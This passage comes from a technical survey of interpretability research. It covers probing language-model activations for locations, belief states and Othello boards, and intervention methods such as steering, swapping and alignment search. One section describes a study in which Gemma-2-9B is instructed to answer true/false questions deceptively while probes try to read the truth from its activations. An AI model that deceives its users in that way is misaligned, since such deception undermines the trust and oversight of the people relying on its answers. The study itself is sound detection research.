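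The language models still do better than averaged word vectors. Llama-2 does better than the article vectors too, even though each article vector is already matched to the right place and a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. The table also shows that $R^2$ is a poor guide to precision, since the article vectors and Pythia have nearly equal scores but Pythia's typical error is half as large.

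Gurnee and Tegmark anticipated that a probe could produce a good map even if the activations only indicate which country a place is in, because the probe can learn each country's coordinates from the labels. Barenholtz found that placing every location at its country's average position gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong position. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average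 position.

Llama-2-7B's activations contain information about location beyond the country. After Barenholtz removed everything that a linear function of the country could predict, a new probe could still partly order places within a country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These results suggest that the model had good information about countries and rough information about positions inside them. Word statistics could supply much of this information. The results don't settle whether the model had anything that should be called a map, and they concern models from 2023.

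### Belief states

Cities and grammar are also flawed test cases because nobody knows exactly what an ideal predictor of text would need to represent about them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by generating their own data from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit visible symbols. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

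One of their examples repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins partway through considers all three positions equally likely. If the next symbol is a 1, it is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer should therefore believe with probability 2/3 that a random bit comes next, and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If another 1 follows, it can't be the fixed 0, so it was the random bit, and the observer now knows that the fixed 0 comes next. In general, if $\eta$ is the current belief state (as a row of probabilities) and the observer sees symbol $x$, the new belief state is

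$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving from each hidden state to each other one. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of a process with three hidden states. The possible belief states, which are probability distributions over those hidden states, form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 activations in the transformer's final residual stream reproduced this fractal closely, even when they fitted it to only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each activation had the wrong label, the fractal collapsed to a point. The fit also improved gradually over training, which suggests that the pattern was not simply a product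 of the transformer's architecture.

Some belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones. In the example above, an observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen a 1 and then a 0 both consider 0 and 1 equally likely next, but they differ in their beliefs about the position in the cycle. Shai and colleagues found that a transformer trained on another process with this property represented such beliefs differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95) but poorly matched differences in the next-symbol predictions (0.31). Like the Manhattan taxi network, it learned more distinctions than it needed for its next output.

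In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) ran a similar test with stricter baselines. He trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols, at three levels of difficulty. In the easy version, most hidden states emit one symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, all states emit similar symbols. All 15 transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible, and linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777.

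X also trained probes on an untrained transformer and on a plain list of the last four symbols. The errors below measure how far the recovered beliefs are from the correct ones. They are smallest in the hard version because beliefs there hardly change from one symbol to the next.

| Difficulty | Error, trained transformer | Error, untrained transformer | Error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
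| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.00040 |

The trained transformers had no reliable advantage over the untrained one, and the list of symbols did at least as well as either. This is probably because the hidden state changes often, so the correct belief depends mostly on the last few symbols. An untrained transformer passes these on in scrambled form, and a weighted sum of them is already close to the answer. An $R^2$ of 0.925 is therefore no evidence that training produced belief states in these networks. Training did improve the result of another test at medium difficulty, in which X sorted the activations into four groups and estimated how the process moves between them. The estimate was closer to the truth with trained activations.

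This doesn't overturn the finding of Shai and colleagues, whose fit improved with training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports the same improvement for a transformer trained on two processes that influence each other, with $R^2$ reaching at least 0.992 for both. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the method to Qwen 3.5 9B, a general-purpose language model that has to learn each process from the sequence it is given. The fit is visibly weaker over the first 250 tokens, where the model still predicts poorly. If the probe were only reading recent symbols that the model passes along, it should fit about as well early in the sequence as later, so the weaker early fit is some evidence that the model learns to compute the beliefs.

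Even an untrained network is a rough baseline, because training changes many things at once. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes more closely matched controls for a model trained on text with a planted hidden variable that moves step by step around a ring of eight values. One control model was trained on text without the variable, and another on text in which the variable jumped at random to any of the other values. Tracking the variable was just as useful for the second control, but its text had no ring structure to learn.

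### What a failed probe shows

Some staircases have a switch at each end, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. This relation is called exclusive-or. Suppose one layer of a network stores the two switch positions as activations $a$ and $b$, each 0 for down or 1 for up. Together, $a$ and $b$ are enough to tell whether the light is on.

A linear probe would need a score $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ that is positive when the light is on and not otherwise. This gives four requirements:

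| $a$ | $b$ | Light | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off | $c \le 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | On | $w_1 + c > 0$ |
| 0 | 1 | On | $w_2 + c > 0$ |
| 1 | 1 | Off | $w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$ |

Adding the two "on" requirements gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. Adding the two "off" requirements gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$. These contradict each other, so no linear probe gets all four cases right, and the best one gets three. If the four cases are equally common, a linear regression probe does no better than predicting 0.5 every time, for an $R^2$ of 0.

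A probe with a single hidden unit, $m = \max(0,\, a+b-1)$, solves the problem exactly, because the light is on when

$$a + b - 2m = 1$$

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" when features share dimensions and only a non-linear decoder can recover a feature.

The more powerful probe's success doesn't show whether the network computes the state of the light. One network might store the switch positions and never combine them, while another combines them in its next layer and uses the result. At the layer where both store only $a$ and $b$, the linear probe fails on both networks and the more powerful probe succeeds on both. A linear probe on the next layer could distinguish them, because if the second network has added $m$ to its activations, the state of the light is now a weighted sum of those activations. The researcher would still have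 to check an untrained network, since a layer with many random hidden units can also make exclusive-or linearly decodable by chance.

A probe can also miss information because it reads from too few tokens. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations while the model is still reasoning. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, only slightly better than chance. A probe that used activations from many tokens was right 87.98% of the time, and it fell to chance when trained on random labels. The answer was therefore decodable, but not from every token. The choice of labels can matter just as much, as it did when researchers relabeled the discs on the Othello board.

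Shai and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. No single layer of their transformer linearly represented the belief states, but all the layers' activations combined did. They also describe a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that predicts this process perfectly without linearly representing the belief states. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will find the beliefs an ideal observer would hold, even when researchers know which beliefs to look for.

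## Testing whether the network uses what a probe reads

A probe only reads activations, so its success can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations partway through a run and let the network finish. If the output changes as expected from what the activations are thought to represent, the network probably uses them to represent that.

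### Erasing, steering and swapping

Suppose a probe has found a direction $v$, a vector of length one, that seems to encode some variable. The activations $h$ extend along it by $v \cdot h$. A researcher can remove this component, add to it, or replace it with the same component from another input:

$$h_{\text{erase}} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

$$h_{\text{steer}} = h + \alpha v$$

$$h_{\text{swap}} = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

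| Intervention | Expected result if the network uses the variable |
|---|---|
| Erase | Answers that depend on the variable get worse, and other answers stay the same |
| Steer | The answer shifts as far as the change in the variable implies |
| Swap | The answer fits the source's value of the variable and the original input in every other respect |

Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one to the tens column, which gives 91. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. If a language model encodes the carry along a direction $v$ in its activations, a researcher can run it on 27 + 64, replace the component along $v$ with the one from a run on 18 + 11, and expect the answer 81. This test is demanding because the researcher predicts one particular wrong answer. Erasing the component along $v$ is a less specific test, and a model can sometimes compensate for the loss, so a small effect doesn't prove that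 the model never used the direction.

Distributed alignment search learns the direction $v$ by optimization. It starts from a random $v$, does the swap on many pairs of inputs, compares each output with the predicted one, and adjusts $v$ to reduce the difference. The network's parameters stay fixed. If the search fails, the network probably doesn't encode the variable linearly at that point. Success is harder to interpret, because the search selects directions for their effect on the output.

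### Why plain probes favor quiet directions

A probe can read a variable very accurately along a direction that has almost no effect on the output, even when the network uses the variable. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trace this to how regression assigns weights.

Activations can vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Principal components are a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, so the regression can set the weight on each one separately. Let $z$ be an activation's coordinate on one component and $f$ the variable, both measured from their averages. The regression minimizes

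$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples, $n$, gives

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,f)}{\operatorname{var}(z) + \lambda/n}$$

A plain probe has no penalty on large weights, so $\lambda = 0$ and each weight is the covariance divided by the variance alone. If a coordinate hardly varies, even a tiny covariance produces a large weight, and a tiny covariance can arise by chance. In a random sample of size $n$, a coordinate unrelated to the variable typically has a covariance of about $\sigma_z \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the variable. Its weight is about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ shrinks.

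For example, take 8,000 examples of a variable with a variance of 1, and two coordinates:

| Coordinate | Variance | Covariance with the variable | Weight, $\lambda = 0$ | Weight, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the network | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Quiet and unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

The plain probe points mostly along the quiet coordinate. This hardly affects its predictions, because a coordinate that typically varies by 0.01 changes them by only about 0.01. But two inputs barely differ on the quiet coordinate, so a swap along the probe's direction moves the useful coordinate only about 5% of the way to its value in the source input. When the probe is trained with the penalty, the swap moves the useful coordinate almost all the way.

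### A toy transformer and Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested this on the small transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on a process with three hidden states. For that process, one can calculate the correct beliefs and the prediction that should follow from any belief. Emneby and colleagues steered the network toward 496 beliefs, each time making the smallest change to the activations that produced the target reading on the probe.

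Emneby and colleagues also studied how the language model Llama-2-7B completes prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that directions for such facts can influence language models' answers, so if a probe's direction had no influence, that would count against the probe. For each direction, Emneby and colleagues replaced the component at one person's name with the component from another person's name, the source, and measured the mean squared error between the model's expected decade and the source's.

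| Network and method | Error in reading the variable | Error after intervention | Angle from the alignment search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer, plain probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer, regularized probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, plain probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, regularized probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
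| Llama-2-7B, alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the plain probe read the variable best, but intervening with it barely changed the output. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A researcher who tested only this probe could have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use birth years encoded at this layer. The toy transformer also uses its beliefs, but not along the directions that reproduce the fractal most accurately.

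Testing a probe on new data doesn't reliably show whether the network uses what the probe reads. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the Llama data, the plain probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, which would have been a warning. On the toy transformer, however, the plain probe read held-out beliefs about ten times more accurately than the regularized one, even though steering with it had no effect.

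The regularized probe's agreement with alignment search is informative because the two methods optimize different things. Emneby and colleagues fitted each probe only to read the variable. They did use intervention error to choose $\lambda$, but from only about a dozen values. The best regularized probe on Llama-2-7B gave little weight to a component with about 6,700 times the variance of the probe's own direction, so regularization does not simply pick the directions that vary most.

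The theory explains the toy result less completely. Emneby and colleagues fitted that probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise, yet one component with almost no variance held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. They don't explain why that component covaried with the beliefs. Control was also far from complete on Llama-2-7B. The typical miss, converted from squared errors, fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with the regularized probe and 2.5 with alignment search. Intervention errors rose again when the penalty $\lambda$ became too large.

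### Features that a probe reads and a model ignores

A single probe direction can mix features a model uses with others it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements true or false, while a probe read from its activations whether each statement was really true.

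The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break up the probe's direction. This second network rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, here 16,384 features, each with its own direction. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

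Removing 16 features shared by both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general damage. Removing probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing shared ones. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap in flipped answers was smaller, with 12.2% flipped by removing shared features and 8.5% by removing probe-only ones.

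The study's title overstates its result. Erasing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe did find something the model uses. Selecting features by their alignment with the probe did not identify the important ones, but selecting them by both alignment and how strongly they were active flipped 17.6% of answers with just 16 features.

It is also unclear what the shared features represent. In one test of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before the intervention. The intervention flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features might encode a judgment about each statement, or just a general tendency to answer "True".

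Palit and colleagues found that removing toxicity features from Gemma-2-2B left its next word unchanged. When they instead removed features that mattered only for the next word, that word changed in every case, while the average toxicity score fell only from 102.5 to 101.8. This is good evidence that the two sets of features have different functions. But it doesn't show that the model never uses the toxicity features, which might affect words much later in its reply. An intervention can show that a model uses a variable only if the researcher measures an output that should depend on it.

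### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 0 for the original input and 1 for the source, but later layers ignore it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. Swapping both activations changes them from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Now suppose the researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

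$$h_{\text{swap}} = (0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right)$$

The output rises to ½. The swap has used a difference that the network ignores to change a part of the network that neither input would have changed.

Changing a network's activations along a direction can change its output even if the network doesn't normally use the information a probe reads from that direction. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They found an example in GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. They took sentences where the right name came first and sentences where it came second, and swapped activations between them along one direction in an MLP layer. This changed the model's choice of name. But the part of the direction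 that best distinguished the two kinds of sentence had no effect on the layer's output, and the part that did affect the output hardly differed between them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition also classifies good explanations as illusions. A network might store a variable along a direction that the next step only partly reads, and swapping along the whole direction would be reasonable in that case. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

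Swapping the entire activation as well is a useful check. It requires no training and transfers only what the network computed for the source. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that directions from alignment search often score higher than this full swap. On the CausalGym benchmark, the directions' median score is two to three times that of the full swap. That would be strange if the scores measured what the network does, since the full swap includes the part of the activation along those directions.

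Their explanation is that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Suppose the input changes the first of two activations by 1, and the output is the sum of both. Swapping both activations raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction with the largest effect raises it by 1.207, because this also raises the second activation, which the input never changed. Swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers the second activation by the same amount and lowers the output by 0.207.

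Alignment search finds such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared at the last state before the output in 14 models. They also found that the usual objective produced effects deeper in the network at places where the full swap had no significant effect. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, since swaps can produce effects that the network would not, but much of this comes from how researchers choose the direction.

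### A carry that the model doesn't need

The check is less useful when the variable is only one part of a calculation. In the addition example, swapping the entire activation could replace the whole sum, not just the carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues studied this case in *Parasite Features* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Ordinary alignment search, which only rotates the activations before swapping, could not reliably control the carry, but a slightly more flexible search succeeded by also being able to stretch and skew two dimensions.

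But with those two dimensions erased, the model still got 98.8% of sums right. The simpler explanation is that the search had joined two unrelated directions, one that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one and another that changed the answer by ten, though the model could instead have compensated for the erasure. The same technique could also make the presence of a carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

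They produced an even clearer case in Pythia-1B, where the search made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. They also proved that a linear map can join two directions whenever one separates the inputs clearly enough and the other steers the output. But for genuine agreement between subject and verb, the direction that separated the inputs lined up with the one that steered the output.

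### Matching any network to any algorithm

The problem gets worse with nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any invertible map from activations to variables, they can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations differ for every input and that, for each possible answer, some setting of those activations produces it. Researchers can then choose a map under which every swap produces activations that give the answer the algorithm predicts. As with an overly powerful probe, the match comes from the map rather than the network.

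This also happens in practice. In a task that asks whether two pairs of items both match or both differ, an untrained network with random parameters gave the predicted answer after more than 80% of swaps made using nonlinear maps. In the name task, untrained Pythia language models did so after 100% of swaps. The maps also largely succeeded in trained versions of the two smallest models, which had never learned the task.

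The proof guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, it failed. This suggests testing every map on inputs that differ substantially from those used to find it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also recommends judging such questions by generalization and prediction.

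Another defense is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps became more successful roughly as the model learned the task, whereas powerful nonlinear maps succeeded from the start of training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they can't formally justify the restriction. It would also miss any variable that a network encodes nonlinearly, and linear maps can mislead too, as the carry in Llama-3.1-8B shows.

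### Does the test assume a world model?

Richens and colleagues raise a more general objection. Researchers often conclude that an agent has a world model because its behavior changes appropriately when they edit its internal representation of the world. This "risks circular reasoning", they argue, because expecting an agent to behave well after such edits is close to assuming that it already has a causal model.

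The objection fails because researchers measured the consistency in the experiments above rather than assuming it, and the result was often negative. The plain probe on Llama-2-7B, for example, failed even though the model uses birth years. Good behavior doesn't guarantee a positive result, since the lookup-table agent described earlier answers every question perfectly but would fail this test.

The objection is stronger against methods that use the expected answers to find the representation. Richens and colleagues note that when researchers supply the labels, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Alignment search relies on those answers even more, because it trains directly on the consistency it later reports. Its results are more convincing when the direction it finds also works on questions not used in the search. For example,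 a researcher could find a direction for the carry using two-digit sums and then test it, without further training, on three-digit sums or on subtraction.

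## The board inside Othello-playing networks

Othello-GPT suits these tests because anyone can work out the true board from the moves and compare it with a probe's output. The network gets only the transcript, which lists each move but not the discs it flips. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black may open at C5, which traps the disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White may answer at C6, which traps the same disc on a diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The transcript then reads "C5, C6", with no mention of D5, even though the disc there has changed color twice.

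The players in the training games chose randomly among the legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move zero. After the moves C5 and C6, Black can legally play C7, D6, E3 or F4, so each should get 25%.

### Probes for black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones with one hidden layer, on three versions of the network. The table gives the error rate at each version's best layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

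| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on about 140,000 championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe does only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Even if it identified every empty square correctly, an error rate of 20.4% would mean that it got the color wrong on about 43% of the filled squares, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

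Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this board. If an edit makes the network treat D5 as black after the moves C5 and C6, for example, the legal moves it predicts for Black should change from C7, D6, E3 and F4 to B7, C7, E3, F3 and F4. They edited the board by adjusting the activations at the latest move in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onward, because the next layer could undo a change made at only one layer.

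Each edit was scored by taking as many of the network's top choices as the altered board had legal moves, then counting both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially strong evidence, because the network can't have learned from its training games how to respond to boards that never occur in them.

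### Probes for "mine" and "yours"

A nonlinear probe might work out part of the board itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The two kinds of label change at different times:

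| Transcript | Player to move | C5 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | Black, "yours" | Black, "yours" |
| C5, C6 | Black | Black, "mine" | White, "yours" |

With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. With the old labels they reached only 75%, on the same network.

The old labels caused the same problem as the staircase light with two switches. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. Write $m = 1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and $p = 1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The color, with 1 for black and $-1$ for white, is then the product

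$$c = m \cdot p$$

A weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ can't reproduce this product, but a probe with a hidden layer can. So the nonlinear probe probably had to do little more than combine "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it was.

The relative labels also fit the task better. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, whatever their color, so a network that labels discs "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules for both players.

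Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the network's internal board, by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc, it made an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

Othello-GPT's board was linearly readable, but a researcher in 2022 who had used only linear probes could have reported that it had no readable board. Those probes failed because they looked for black and white pieces, which is how people who watch Othello think of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear,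 but someone calculating gravitational forces might call it linear, because gravity depends on the squared distance. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence against a linear representation of one particular variable, and the network may still represent a closely related variable linearly.

### How much of the board the network had to work out

A probe could score well without the network tracking any flips, because most of the information about which squares are empty, and some about who owns each disc, is available directly from the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this goes. He trained classifiers on simple facts about each square, namely whether anyone had played there, which player, and how long ago. These facts describe the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. He then calculated how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score each probe closed:

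$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}$$

For black and white, the linear probe was right 74% of the time and the baseline 80%, so the probe's accuracy can be achieved without information about flips. For "mine" and "yours", the linear probe was right 99% of the time and the baseline 81%, so the probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. This is much better evidence that the network computes the effects of flips.

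*Emergent Linear Representations* showed that the network responds to edits along these directions, but there might have been a second copy of the board elsewhere in the activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a test in which researchers erased the two directions that a probe used for each square, then trained a new linear probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than a random guess among three answers. The new probe therefore found no second copy, although one might be encoded nonlinearly.

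A network can also have a readable board that it doesn't use. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. One with a single layer and a single attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from single-layer networks. But editing the board in these networks did not change the predicted moves to match, as it did in a four-layer network.

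The failure probably occurs because a board that appears after the last layer comes too late for the network to work out which discs a move would trap. After that layer, the network only converts the residual stream into move scores, using weighted sums. In the eight-layer network, Hazineh and colleagues likewise found that edits worked mainly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although linear probes were almost perfectly accurate there.

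### One board or 192 separate directions

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of three labels on 64 squares. Those directions could be unrelated, in which case "the board" would be only the researcher's name for a collection of separate facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for a common structure. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label, and uses the activations $h$ to fill in a matrix $B(h)$ that connects them:

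$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B(h)\, f_c$$

One probe used the same vectors for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on every square. It was as accurate as the ordinary probe, at 99%, and edits based on it worked almost perfectly, even when they changed several squares at once. Its vectors for the squares themselves formed a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board were visible.

The probe has 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary one, which overstates how much structure it found. Only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square are enough, or 128 in all, compared with the new probe's 104. The layout of the square vectors is better evidence of a shared structure. A claim of structural correspondence would also require the network to use that layout, which this evidence doesn't show.

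In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on several variants of Othello. In one, a move flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line, and in another, it removes the trapped discs from the board. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every variant. When a single network had learned two variants, directions found with one game could edit the network's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions.

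The researchers also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled square names. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 (1 would mean identical). A single rotation per layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated the same way. The network therefore arranged the two boards similarly, even though the moves had different names.

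### Many small rules

None of this shows how the network computes the board from the moves. The simplest part is finding the empty squares, because a played square never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to later positions. A linear probe separated empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it. Other heads attend only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

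Working out who owns each disc is harder. In 2024, Lin and colleagues traced one of the rules that the network uses for this in its first two layers:

- If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

This rule is often right. A disc played on A4 must trap at least one disc, and if it trapped those on B4 and C4 against one on D4, all four discs now belong to the opponent. But the move may have trapped discs along a different line and left B4 and C4 unchanged. The rule still applies and marks them wrongly. When this happened, the network took more layers to reach the correct board, as other rules outweighed the mistake.

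Lin and colleagues found similar rules in the part of the network that picks legal moves. These rules respond to patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is an empty square followed by one or more opposing discs and then one of the player's own. A row of eight squares allows 42 such patterns, counting both directions. The rows and columns together allow 672 and the diagonals 364, for a total of 1,036.

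They treated each neuron in the MLP layers as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision $P$ (how often a pattern is present when the neuron is on) with recall $R$ (how often the neuron is on when a pattern is present):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In the fifth, sixth and seventh layers alone, such neurons covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% with a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to a single move.

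Removing one of these neurons mainly affected the probability of its own move, but the effects were small and no single neuron was essential. In the fourth to seventh layers, removing one lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other moves by 0.03%. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by 15%. The neurons there apparently lower probabilities that earlier layers have raised too far, perhaps to keep all legal moves equally probable.

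### Why the network can't update its board move by move

Othello-GPT can't take its finished board from one move and update it for the next, the way a person following a game would, because each layer can read only what earlier layers have produced, even at earlier positions in the transcript.

Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board once per move would take as many layers as there are moves in the longest game, which is 60. The network has eight layers. Suppose it finishes its board for move 20 at layer 5. The calculation for move 21 can't use that board until layer 6, so a board built from it is ready at layer 6 at the earliest. Continuing this way, the boards for moves 22 and 23 are ready at layers 7 and 8, and the board for move 24 would need a ninth layer.

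The network must compute every board from the moves and from earlier boards that are still incomplete. A component that calculated exactly which discs flip would need their previous owners, which depend on all the earlier flips. A rule that is usually right can work without this information, and later rules can correct its mistakes. With eight layers and thousands of neurons in each half of the network, a large set of overlapping rules is a natural solution. This argument rules out calculating each board exactly from the one before, but not every compact method. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network has also learned a single short algorithm.

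### What the rules leave out

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons* automates the search that Lin and colleagues began. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's legal-move accuracy stayed high when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but fell sharply when they removed the neurons, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

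The researchers also tested the rules one line at a time. For each square, they removed all the neurons whose rules matched one pattern that makes the square legal. They then compared positions where that pattern made the square legal with positions where a different pattern did.

| Effect on the square's probability | Pattern whose neurons were removed | Different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
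| Fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
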